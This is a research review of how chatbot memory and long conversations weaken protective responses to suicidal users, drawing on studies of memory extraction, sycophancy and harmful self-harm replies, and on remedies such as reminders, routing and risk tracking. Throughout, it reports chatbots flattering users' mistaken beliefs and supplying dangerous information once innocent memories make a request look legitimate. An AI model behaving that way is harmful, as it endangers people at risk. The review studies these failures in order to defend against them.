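She first asks for help with the note giving away her cat. Because the disclosure is missing, the chatbot has no reason to see this as a warning sign. A few days later she asks for information that a chatbot should withhold from someone who may be suicidal, and gives no reason. Without any memory, the chatbot would have refused and asked whether she was safe. But the notes describe a practical woman who copes by walking and dislikes fuss, so it assumes a harmless motive and answers.

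Either failure can begin at any of the three steps:

| Step | How the warning gets lost | How familiarity does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The software leaves out the disclosure because it is sensitive | It keeps her dislike of helplines but not the chatbot's reasons for suggesting one |
| Retrieval | The disclosure is in the store, but a message about a cat does not resemble it | Notes about walks and coping resemble a message about distress |
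| Insertion | The disclosure arrives among dozens of trivial notes | The instruction to personalise makes her preferences look like orders |

A chatbot can fail the same person through both missed accumulation, as with the cat note, and erosion, as with the dangerous request. The Raines' lawyers allege that ChatGPT did this.

### Whether the warning survives

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about its users. Eighty users requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it to the study. Of these, 65 had memory entries, 2,050 in total. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries, and ChatGPT had created the rest without an explicit request. About half the entries contained psychological information, such as fears, wishes or beliefs.

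Under OpenAI's stated policy, ChatGPT should not store sensitive information, including health information, unless the user asks. Yet 35% of the participants in Dash and colleagues' study had health information in their ChatGPT memory. This percentage is approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on personal data. Dash and colleagues did not count suicidal disclosures separately.

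If ChatGPT followed the privacy rule perfectly, it would discard Dana's disclosure but could still remember that she dislikes helplines. Because it follows the rule unevenly, no one can predict what it will remember. Losing the disclosure matters because, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, past self-harm and suicide attempts are the strongest predictors of suicide, and most AI systems have no access to that history.

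Storing the disclosure is not enough if the model makes no use of it. Min and colleagues built 1,584 simulated users from the donated chat histories of 22 people and ran 14,256 simulations, each 60 chats long. In two-thirds of these, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Some users never mentioned it again, and others came back to it between one and three times. Judge models then checked the chats for support that clinicians would expect:

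| Crisis | Chats missing expected support when the user never returned to it | Chats missing expected support when the user did |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 59.3% | 30.8% |
| Self-harm | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Anxiety | 82.7% | 66.8% |

Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or help plan next steps. It did something clinicians considered unproductive in only about 2% of chats, so a filter for harmful replies would have flagged almost nothing.

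The assistant seems to have relied heavily on the user to bring the crisis up again. This could be due to the notes, retrieval, or the model's decision not to raise the subject, which is sometimes tactful. Min and colleagues warn that an unprompted check-in could be an unwelcome reminder, and they do not recommend more intervention by default. They also didn't test the assistant without memory, so the experiment can't show how much memory helped.

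After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice also pushed the user towards longer-term steps too early, compared with 2.3% in calm parts of the same simulations. This happened most often when the user's recovery had stalled.

### Short profiles and agreement

The first evidence on the opposite failure concerns sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* studied 38 US students who used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers condensed each student's conversation into a memory profile. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

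The changes in this table are in percentage points, relative to replies with no context:

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the full conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

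In three of the models, a short profile increased agreement far more than the whole conversation it came from did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Knowing the user cannot be the whole explanation, because unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks also raised sycophancy, by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama. GPT-5.1's results suggest that a developer can avoid the problem, at least for everyday quarrels.

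Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, traced much of the effect to extraction. They wrote conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals, then asked a model a question that someone with that belief would get wrong. The model received either the full conversation or notes from one of three commercial memory services that developers can add to their apps (Mem0, MemOS and Zep). They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

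On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation, 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. The rates were much lower on science and medicine, at 1.1% with the full conversation and 2.6–3.7% with memory. Dilution cannot explain Mem0's large effect on moral questions, because Mem0 added an average of only 47 tokens.

The notes tended to keep the user's claim and omit the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the average rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the mistaken belief and 42.1% when it had argued against it. The rate fell to 6.9% if the user then accepted the correction, so Mem0 did record the user's change of mind.

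This could matter to someone who is suicidal. Suppose Dana writes that she is a burden to her sister, the chatbot gives several reasons to doubt it, and she does not reply. The saved note might read only that Dana is a burden to her sister, and a month later the model would receive it as background. Bensal and colleagues did not test beliefs like Dana's, so this risk is an inference from their results on moral questions.

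They also tried three fixes on Mem0, which started from a rate of 41.0% on moral questions. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions lowered it to 26.5%. Including the assistant's messages in extraction lowered it to 20.3%, though the notes often attributed the assistant's view to the user. Replacing the notes with a prose summary that recorded who said what lowered it the most, to 12.8%, and slightly improved the model's recall of facts. But the summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, which would be a serious problem for someone whose condition changes over months.

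### Harmless memories and dangerous requests

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that a chatbot should refuse. It describes a failure called intent legitimation, in which true and innocent facts about a user lead the model to infer an innocent motive for a harmful request. In one example, a stored interest in hiking made a dangerous request look like a question about campfires.

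The test used 750 harmful requests in eight categories, 100 of them about self-harm. Ten simulated users had histories of everyday conversation about work, hobbies and plans. Five models each answered the requests without memory, then with three notes selected by each of five memory systems. Harmful replies were counted by an automatic detector, which agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample.

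Averaging the published rates across the five models gives the size of the effect for each system:

| Memory system | Harmful replies, all categories | Harmful replies, self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 5.6% |
| Mem0 | 21.8% | 13.9% |
| MemOS | 25.0% | 19.2% |
| A-Mem | 25.2% | 18.0% |
| LDAgent | 25.2% | 18.0% |
| MemU | 26.4% | 17.5% |

Every system raised the rate of harmful replies about self-harm in every model, but by very different amounts. In DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 1% to between 20.4% and 39.8%. In GPT-4o-mini, which started with the highest rate, 16%, it rose only to between 16.6% and 21.8%. The smallest of those increases could be due to chance.

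Because each request was identical with and without memory, this comparison measures erosion more directly than most tests of long conversations do. But it covers only part of a protective response. The detector checked whether a reply gave usable harmful help, so a curt refusal with no word of concern would pass. The requests were also single messages, and newer models have since replaced all five models tested.

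Mem0 did the least damage here but the most in the sycophancy test. Guo and colleagues attribute its better result here to its abstract notes, which give the model less detail to build an innocent explanation from. Bensal and colleagues say similarly compressed notes lost the assistant's corrections. If both are right, shortening the notes to reduce the damage here may make sycophancy worse.

Harmful replies generally became more common as chatbots were given more memory. With GPT-4o-mini and MemOS, the rate of harmful replies about self-harm rose from 16.9% with one memory note to 28.5% with ten. Adding a profile of the user's personality to the usual three notes raised the rate from 21.8% to 33.0%. Adding conversations on a single theme, such as loneliness or money trouble, increased harmful replies mainly for requests related to that theme.

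Some users received harmful replies more often than others. A harder version of the test tailored the requests to each user's life. The user with the highest rate in Qwen3-235B had lost relatives and friends and relied on the assistant emotionally, and memory raised her rate of harmful replies from 15.8% to an average of 37.1%. For a user who mostly discussed daily routines, the rate rose from 6.6% to 13.9%. Each user had different requests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

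The published self-harm case concerns Audrey, a simulated user who says she wants to die and asks for dangerous information. None of the notes that the memory systems retrieved contained a warning of danger. MemOS and MemU retrieved notes about how nature calms her and about hikes with her dogs. A-Mem found words of encouragement and advice on stress at work. LDAgent returned summaries that mentioned fishing, pets and a knee injury, and Mem0 returned three fragments with almost no content.

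Guo and colleagues did not publish the replies for this case, so it shows what information a model receives but not how the model uses it. The notes about dogs and walks did not necessarily cause harm. A model could use them to ask what has helped Audrey before and who could be with her now, but it could also mistake them for evidence that she is coping.

### A safety reminder before the reply

Guo and colleagues also tested a remedy that leaves the memories in place. Before the chatbot answers, a model looks for memories that might make the request seem legitimate. It then writes a reminder of two to four sentences telling the chatbot not to treat personal information as an excuse for a dangerous request.

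With GPT-4o-mini, the reminder reduced harmful replies about self-harm in all three systems tested:

| Memory system | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 21.8% | 14.4% |
| MemU | 16.6% | 12.9% |
| A-Mem | 19.4% | 14.2% |

All three results are slightly better than the 16% for the same model with no memory, so the reminder may do more than cancel the effect of the notes. Any strong safety message just before the reply might have helped, but the published comparison does not include a test of such a message without memory. The chatbot's ability to answer questions about the user's past barely changed with MemOS and MemU but dropped considerably with A-Mem.

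More seriously, the instructions for writing the reminder class expressions of hopelessness and psychological distress with illegal and abusive requests, as content that "warrants a refusal to engage". They allow gentle redirection only after a clear refusal. If a person has just said that life is meaningless, this could produce the withdrawal that clinicians warn about, and the detector would score it as safe. A version for suicidal users would need to have the chatbot refuse requests for dangerous information but still respond to the person's distress. No one has tested such a version.

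### What researchers have not been able to study

No study has followed people at risk through months of real use with memory turned on. Such research is hard to do ethically, since researchers cannot provoke a crisis to see how a chatbot responds, and old chat logs can identify people even after names are removed. It also takes many volunteers to produce a little data. Min and colleagues began with 281 eligible people and used the histories of 22. The study of 38 students lasted only two weeks and did not select for people at risk.

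The memory features inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are also largely untested for safety. Developers cannot access them through the companies' interfaces, which is why the student study used a home-made profile and Min and colleagues built their own system. Bensal and colleagues tested commercial services, but those are products for app developers. Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT's own memory stored, but not how it affected later replies.

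Researchers could fill part of this gap without involving anyone at risk. They could open test accounts on a consumer chatbot, make a scripted disclosure in one chat, hold several ordinary chats, and then send the same message from accounts with memory on and off. Comparing accounts with and without the disclosure would separate the effect of losing a warning from the effect of the chatbot's familiarity with the user. Data donated by users could show how often real disclosures are kept as memory entries.

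### Why deleting memory solves only half the problem

If Dana deletes her memory, the chatbot no longer has the notes that made her dangerous request look reasonable. It also loses any record of her disclosure, so the message about the cat will look innocent every time.

Two studies suggest that chatbots provide better continuity and safer advice when they have information about the user. *MACBT* (2026) describes a system that supports cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment. The system scored 0.87 for continuity between sessions without memory, 1.48 with a general summary of past sessions and 2.38 with detailed records. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) tested health and financial advice. Replies to highly vulnerable users improved from 3 to almost 4 on a seven-point safety scale when the prompt included details of their circumstances. Neither study measured responses to suicidal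 disclosures.

Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested more directly how models respond when a user discloses a mental health condition. He gave models 176 tasks to carry out with simulated tools, preceded by a short description of the user's job and hobbies, which in one version also mentioned a mental health condition. The basic description alone tended to make models refuse harmful tasks more often, and the disclosure often increased refusals slightly further, but many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

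This seems to contradict the finding that personal memories make harmful replies more common. The relevance of the personal facts may explain the difference. Yildirim's description had nothing to do with the task, whereas a memory system retrieves notes that resemble the request, and those are the most likely to provide an excuse for it.

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off in turning memory off. Suppose 1,000 people who once disclosed suicidal thoughts each send one message in a new chat. One hundred ask for dangerous information, and 900 only hint at distress. With memory on, the chatbot gives harmful help to 18 of the 100 and misses 450 of the hints. With memory off, it gives harmful help to 6 and misses 700 hints. Turning memory off therefore prevents 12 harmful replies but adds 250 missed hints. The rates for dangerous requests are close to the averages from Guo and colleagues,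 but the rates for hints are made up, because no one has measured them. It is also unknown how many missed hints do as much harm as one dangerous answer.

A developer could try to keep only the warnings, as OpenAI's separate safety summaries roughly aim to do, but the warnings may still make the chatbot less useful. In Yildirim's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's average score on harmless tasks was 59.5% with no description of the user, 50.7% with the user's job and hobbies, and 44.6% once the description mentioned a mental health condition. A person who told a chatbot about thoughts of self-harm might still find it less useful long after recovering. Some people will delete the chatbot's memory of them for that reason, and it will then have no way to detect whether the thoughts come back.

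## Restoring protective behaviour during a conversation

Deleting a chatbot's memory removes the influence of earlier chats, but not the effects of a current chat that has already run to 400 turns. To address those, a developer needs to restore protective behaviour during the conversation, which is called re-anchoring. There is some experimental evidence that correcting a single bad reply makes the next few safer, but much less evidence that re-anchoring works in a finished product.

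### Forms of re-anchoring

The main forms differ in what they change, and so in which cause of erosion they could address:

| Form | What it changes | Cause it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating instructions at intervals | Adds text near the newest message, whatever the user has written | Dilution |
| Inserting a reminder when risk appears | Adds similar text, but only after a check finds signs of danger | Dilution |
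| Rewriting a reply before the user sees it | Replaces the reply, and so the history that later replies build on | The precedent set by earlier replies |
| Passing the conversation to another model | Changes the model and keeps the history | Safety training that copes badly with long conversations |
| Starting afresh | Removes the history and keeps the model | Anything caused by the history |

Activation capping and split-softmax could also re-anchor a model, though only for developers who can alter its internal calculations.

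### One conversation under a schedule and under a trigger

Dana's conversation from the earlier example averages 250 tokens a turn. She discloses suicidal thoughts at turn 10, asks at turn 230 for help with the note giving away her cat, and discloses suicidal thoughts again at turn 400.

Under a fixed schedule, the software repeats the crisis instructions every 60 turns. At turn 10 it has not yet sent a reminder, but the system prompt is only about 2,500 tokens back. At turn 230 the latest reminder is 50 turns old. At turn 400 the latest is 40 turns old and is followed by about 10,000 tokens of other text. All six reminders so far came while the user was writing about something else.

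With a risk trigger, a classifier reads each message and adds the instructions when it finds signs of danger. It fires at turns 10 and 400, so the model gets the reminder when it is needed. It may also fire at turn 95, when she jokes that one more cover letter will kill her. It does not fire at turn 230, because the message about the cat looks harmless. The scheduled reminders would not help much there either, since the model would still have to connect the cat with something she wrote 55,000 tokens earlier.

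The difference is larger across many users. By OpenAI's estimate, about five in 10,000 messages show signs of suicidal thinking. Over 10,000 messages, a reminder every 60 turns would appear about 167 times, with only about an 8% chance that any of them accompanied a risky message. A trigger that caught 90% of the risky messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would add 14 or 15 reminders, four or five of them with risky messages. However, a scheduled reminder keeps some influence over later turns and does not depend on a classifier detecting risk, so a developer could reasonably use both.

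Reminders also get diluted as the conversation grows. A single 300-token reminder makes up only 0.3% of a 100,000-token context. If the software adds one every 60 turns and keeps the old ones, reminders make up only about 2% of the text, however long the chat becomes. A reminder's position may help more than its share of the text. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, repeating the system prompt worked better than split-softmax late in the conversation.

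Old reminders could even lead the model to ignore new ones. By turn 400, Dana's chat would contain six crisis reminders, each followed by ordinary help with a cover letter, and the model might respond to the next reminder the same way.

### Rewriting one message

The SIM-VAIL audit provides the most direct test of correcting a conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. They changed one message at that point, let the chatbot continue, and compared the result with an unchanged branch. The published results cover 482 branched conversations, although the methods section gives 518. None came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had produced only two suitable conversations.

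In one experiment, researchers rewrote the user's message that came just before the chatbot's bad reply. The rewrite kept the same person, situation and tone but put less pressure on the chatbot. The chatbot then answered both versions afresh, and its replies to the lower-pressure version were much less concerning.

In the other experiment, they left the user's message alone and replaced the bad reply with a safer one. The simulated user responded to it, and the chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in the unchanged branch. The published test statistics imply an average improvement of about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with about 1.7 for the calmer user message. The chatbots' replies therefore depended more on what the user had just written than on the chatbots' own previous replies, but a developer can only rewrite the chatbot's reply.

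The safer reply still had a detectable benefit of about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale over the next five turns. The best estimate is that this benefit shrank by 0.03 points per turn. At that rate, about a third of it would be gone within the five turns and all of it after about 13. But the decline was not statistically significant, so the benefit may not have faded at all. Five turns are too few to show whether one correction would still help a person who keeps talking for weeks.

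These results support correcting a conversation early. If one bad reply makes the following replies worse, correcting the first prevents more harm than correcting the tenth. But Weilnhammer and colleagues intervened only at the first bad reply, so they did not show that an early correction works better than a late one. The simulated user also wrote new messages after the safer reply, so some of the benefit may have come from a calmer user, which would be just as welcome in a real conversation.

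Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest a product feature based on this idea, in which a classifier detects early escalation and triggers an edit before the user sees the reply. They did not test this feature. In their experiment, they identified bad replies from scores given to finished conversations. A product would have to identify them within seconds, and would miss some bad replies and rewrite some good ones. They also queried the models without the products' own system prompts, safety software or memory. The scores covered every kind of concerning behaviour, so the effect on replies about suicide alone could be larger or smaller.

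### OpenAI's routing to other models

A week after its statement about long conversations, OpenAI published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which said it planned to send conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking when its system detected signs of acute distress, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI argued that reasoning models spend longer working through the context, and that in its tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better.

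OpenAI was testing the system by late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that routing happens message by message, that each switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will say which model is active if asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that some users were angry that they could not turn routing off or easily tell when it happened, and one complained of "silent overrides".

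In October OpenAI switched to sending the sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses*. The company's reason, quoted in Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*, was that Instant now performed as well as GPT-5 Thinking on sensitive questions.

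In December OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and cheaper Go plan to reasoning models, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports. The Decoder points out that this also meant OpenAI stopped routing distressed users on those plans, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI justified the change by saying GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

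If the default model had become as good as the model it routed conversations to, there was little reason to keep routing. But OpenAI did not support either decision with a comparison of routed and unrouted replies late in the same conversations. In October 2025 it listed re-routing among its recent changes but gave no separate figure for its effect. In May 2026, after making GPT-5.5 Instant the default, OpenAI attributed better performance in long conversations to training and short safety notes about earlier context, and did not mention routing.

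Anthropic's takeover test gives some idea of what a handover can achieve, because it also has one model continue a conversation that another began. According to Anthropic, the new model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction. Scores varied widely between Claude models, so a handover's success probably depends heavily on which model takes over.

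Sycophancy may be harder to correct during a conversation than unsafe replies about self-harm. When Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected those conversations for bad replies, so the figures are not comparable with the self-harm results. Haiku did best because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, though testers sometimes found its pushback excessive.

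Routing each message separately also has a weakness, because the original model can resume right after a disclosure. Suppose a better model answers Dana's disclosure at turn 400. If her next message is about her cover letter, the original model answers it with the same 400 turns in its context. The better reply also stays in the context, which should help a little, judging by SIM-VAIL.

### Anthropic's long-conversation reminders

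Anthropic's approach is to repeat instructions. Its 2025 system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 state that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". They say that Anthropic may add a set of reminders to the end of the user's message, and that Claude should follow them if they are relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. Placing the reminders next to the newest message makes sense if dilution is the problem. The prompts don't give the reminders' wording, how long a conversation must be before they appear, or any measurement of their effect.

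Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, complains that the reminder turned Claude from a collaborator into a critic, and that users could see the change. He wants safety mechanisms to stay invisible. ChatGPT users had complained of the opposite, that OpenAI switched models without telling them. These complaints don't show how many people felt either way, but they suggest that both hidden and visible corrections can damage trust. Developers might do better to tell users that corrections happen, and to make the corrections gentle enough not to feel like accusations.

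Anthropic later changed the surrounding instructions. In its 2025 prompts, it told Claude to watch for "escalating detachment from reality" during a conversation. By April 2026, it had added to the Claude Opus 4.7 prompt that reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as detachment (*System Prompts*, 2026). This should reduce needless suspicion of users who merely disagree. The prompts do not include a reason for the change, so it may be unrelated to the complaints.

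Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, shows that the reminder was still in use. It also instructs Claude to raise its concerns kindly when signs of a mental health problem emerge during a conversation, and to avoid "recounting or auditing" the conversation or its own earlier behaviour. This could make the shift in tone less abrupt, but earlier bad advice may go uncorrected. If Claude had agreed at turn 380 that Dana was a burden to her sister, a kind reply at turn 400 that ignored this would leave her thinking Claude still believed it.

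Even a fully effective reminder would restore only what the developer's instructions contain. The same prompt advises Claude not to ask safety assessment questions when it suspects a crisis, whereas Mental Health First Aid International recommends asking directly about plans and timing. Which approach is better for a chatbot is a clinical question that re-anchoring cannot settle.

Putting reminders inside the user's message also creates a security problem, because users can type fake ones. To address this, Anthropic tells Claude that genuine reminders never reduce its restrictions, so Claude has reason to distrust any that would.

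Anthropic's published self-harm tests leave out the system prompt, so they do not show how well the reminders work. Willison (2026) found in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that important parts of Claude's instructions remain unpublished, so outsiders can test only part of the arrangement. Anthropic could measure the reminders' effect fairly easily by ending a set of long conversations with the same disclosure, with and without the reminder, and counting protective responses. It would also need to add the reminder to long conversations with no sign of danger, to see how often Claude became cold or suspicious.

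### Break reminders

Break reminders, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025 and California requires for minors who use companion chatbots, resemble re-anchoring only superficially, because they prompt the user to pause but leave the model's input unchanged. If a user stops at turn 400 and returns to the same chat the next day, the model still receives the same 400 turns.

A break could still protect her in other ways. She might feel better in the morning, talk to her sister in the meantime, or use the chatbot less. Using it less would reduce her exposure to failures, though it would not repair an eroded safeguard. At a constant failure rate of 0.1% per reply, receiving 800 replies to risky messages instead of 1,000 would lower the chance of at least one failure from 63% to 55%.

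A notice triggered by the clock could also come at a bad time. It might appear just after someone has disclosed a plan, and suggest that they leave when they most need a reply. OpenAI has not published a separate estimate of the notices' effect, and a legal duty to display them is not evidence that they prevent harm.

A chatbot may also tell people, unprompted, to stop. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reports that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why Claude was doing this. Attributing the behaviour to the long-conversation reminder without evidence would be a mistake.

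### Starting afresh

Starting a new chat removes diluted instructions, bad precedents and accumulated rapport, unless persistent memory brings some of them back. For a clear disclosure, this should restore whatever protection the chatbot offers at the first turn. Microsoft's early limit on Bing sessions was a crude version of this remedy.

But like deleting memory, a reset also removes earlier warnings, such as the disclosure that makes Dana's note about her cat worrying. It therefore helps most when the latest message makes the danger obvious, and can do harm when the danger is clear only from the history. Someone who has confided in the chatbot for weeks may also feel rejected by a reset, and may not explain everything again.

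Anthropic lets some Claude models end a chat, a feature intended for rare cases such as persistent abuse. The user can't send further messages in that chat but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message to create a new branch. Anthropic has told Claude not to use the feature when a user may be at risk of harming themselves, according to Techyes' *Anthropic claude ai chatbot end harmful conversations*. That exception is sensible because ending the chat would cut off the person who most needs a reply.

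Branching could allow a less drastic reset, in which the software goes back to the point just before the first bad reply and continues from there. This would keep the disclosure at turn 10 but remove the replies that set a bad precedent from the model's input. The user would still remember those replies, so the chatbot would still need to retract anything harmful it had said.

Developers could match the size of the correction to their confidence that something is wrong. A weak sign of danger can justify giving the model a reminder, which it may ignore, because an unnecessary reminder does little harm. Rewriting a reply or changing the model needs stronger evidence, because a mistake may spoil a good answer or noticeably change the chatbot's manner. An automatic reset is hard to justify for a person who may be suicidal, since it discards the information needed for a safer reply.

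## Tracking risk across a whole conversation and between conversations

Conversation-level risk tracking judges risk from everything a user has written so far. A classifier that reads one message at a time would not flag Dana's request at turn 230 for help with the note giving away her cat. Tracking mainly addresses missed accumulation, but a tracker outside the model could also help with erosion by prompting more careful replies after a long history has weakened the model's own caution.

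### A running risk score

The simplest tracker keeps a single number. A classifier scores each message from 0 (harmless) to 1 (openly dangerous), and the software updates a running score:

*new score = 0.9 × old score + the current message's score*

Multiplying by 0.9 makes older messages count for less. The software raises an alarm when the score reaches 0.8.

Suppose a user sends several messages that hint at hopelessness, each scoring 0.3. An alarm that judged each message separately against the same threshold would never go off. The running score is 0.3 after the first message, 0.57 after the second and 0.813 after the third, which triggers the alarm. But a classifier might also give 0.1 to ordinary messages about recipes, and those add up too:

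| Messages so far | Score if each message gets 0.3 | Score if each message gets 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.81 (alarm) | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 2.38 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 2.44 | 0.81 (alarm) |

If every message gets the same score, the running score levels off at ten times that score. A long enough chat will therefore set off the alarm unless the user's harmless messages average below about 0.08. One fix is to count only the part of each score above 0.1. The recipes then add nothing, and the hopeless messages trigger the alarm at the fifth message instead of the third.

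A larger problem is that a message loses half its weight in the score after about seven more messages. In the experiment by Peart and colleagues, the five signs of distress came at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. If each scored 0.3 and everything else scored 0, the running score would reach only 0.68, too low to trigger the alarm. Dana's disclosure at turn 10 would count for almost nothing by turn 230. Replacing 0.9 with 0.999 would preserve about 80% of its weight, but the recipe messages would then trigger the alarm at the ninth message. A running score can detect several hints close together, but taking account of a warning from weeks ago requires a record of what the person said.

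### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier parts of a user's conversations that may matter in "rare, high-risk situations". A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context may be relevant, and how long the model should take it into account. OpenAI has not published the resulting rules.

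Safety summaries differ from ordinary memory in purpose and in how much control the user has:

| | Ordinary memory | Safety summary |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To personalise replies | To recognise a serious risk |
| Content | Preferences and details from chats, files and connected apps | Facts about earlier signs of danger |
| When ChatGPT uses it | When it is likely to improve a reply | Only when it bears on a serious safety concern |
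| How long it lasts | Until the user deletes it or ChatGPT updates it | A limited time, which OpenAI does not specify |
| If the user turns memory off | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise replies | ChatGPT can still use it |

For Dana, a summary might record that she wrote about ending her life but leave out the notes about her walks by the lake and her dislike of helplines, which could make a dangerous request look reasonable. But ChatGPT is meant to use a summary only when it is relevant to a serious concern, and her message about the cat does not look serious until the software connects it with the disclosure. OpenAI has not explained how ChatGPT makes that connection. The summary may also have expired by the time she sends the message.

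OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. It reports that safe-response performance in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. These figures don't isolate the effect of the summaries, because OpenAI had also retrained the model to use earlier context more carefully. Training may account for much of the 50% gain, since the model usually has the earlier messages from a single conversation in its context window already.

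The percentages are also hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the scores before or after the change. If the model originally gave a safe response in 40% of cases, "improved by 50%" could mean three things:

| Meaning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The rate of safe responses rose by half | 40% | 60% |
| The rate rose by 50 percentage points | 40% | 90% |
| The rate of unsafe responses halved | 40% | 70% |

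The first reading is the most natural, but it allows a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave the newer system failing in 70% or 10% of hard cases. Under this reading, the older system's success rate was at most 67% within long conversations and 72% across conversations, because no rate can exceed 100%. It therefore failed in at least a third of the first set of suicide and self-harm cases and at least 28% of the second. OpenAI chose hard cases, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use.

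In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI describes them as generally accurate. However, the factuality average could be 4.34 if about two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, or if about one in six scored 1 and the rest 5. The second case would be much worse, because including an invented suicide plan in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in several later chats, while omitting a real one could leave ChatGPT without information about the danger.

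OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make replies much worse for most people, but the comparison would not reveal a problem confined to the small number of people whose summaries are wrong.

### Detecting dangerous patterns

A more elaborate tracker could follow how a conversation changes instead of adding up message scores. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) propose one in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* for what they call conversational risk accumulation. This occurs when a conversation as a whole breaks a safety policy and a detector that uses the conversation's history can find the danger, even though every turn scores below the alarm threshold on its own.

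A tracker published in July 2026 combines three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening purpose, how much sensitive information the chatbot has revealed about particular people or organisations, and whether the chatbot's refusals are becoming less frequent. It was tested on 1,200 eight-turn conversations about misuse, half of them harmful and half harmless "twins" on similar topics.

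A simple weighted sum of the signals performed badly. When Mishra and colleagues set its threshold to catch 90% of harmful conversations, it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless twins. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, was 0.598, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

A small trained model reached an AUROC of 0.993 and flagged under 1% of the twins. Its AUROC fell to 0.829 after a language model reworded the test's stock phrases, so part of its success had come from recognising those phrases. A version trained to ignore the type of misuse scored 0.919 with both wordings, but it still flagged 17.5% of the reworded twins. On types of misuse absent from its training data, its AUROC ranged from 0.26 to 1.00, so for at least one type it usually ranked harmless conversations as more dangerous than harmful ones.

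The results were also very sensitive to the threshold. In a larger test, raising it from 0.476 to 0.492 reduced the share of ordinary conversations flagged from 100% to 0%. In the published results, the higher threshold also caught more harmful conversations, which is impossible if the same model was run on the same test set. The claim of perfect detection with almost no false alarms is therefore hard to accept without replication.

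These signals would need substantial changes to work for suicidal users. Dana's chat moves from job applications to her divorce, which would raise the first signal even though there is no danger, while a chat that is about suicide from the start might not raise it at all. The second signal is aimed at leaks of private information. The third is the most relevant to erosion, but it uses a list of keywords to detect refusals, and its labels agreed with those of another classifier on only 11.5% of 200 turns.

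Even a better tracker could learn to treat length as a sign of danger. In an older dataset that Mishra and colleagues examined, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless conversation has only one. A detector could get a perfect score on that dataset just by counting messages, then flag everyone who talks to a chatbot for weeks.

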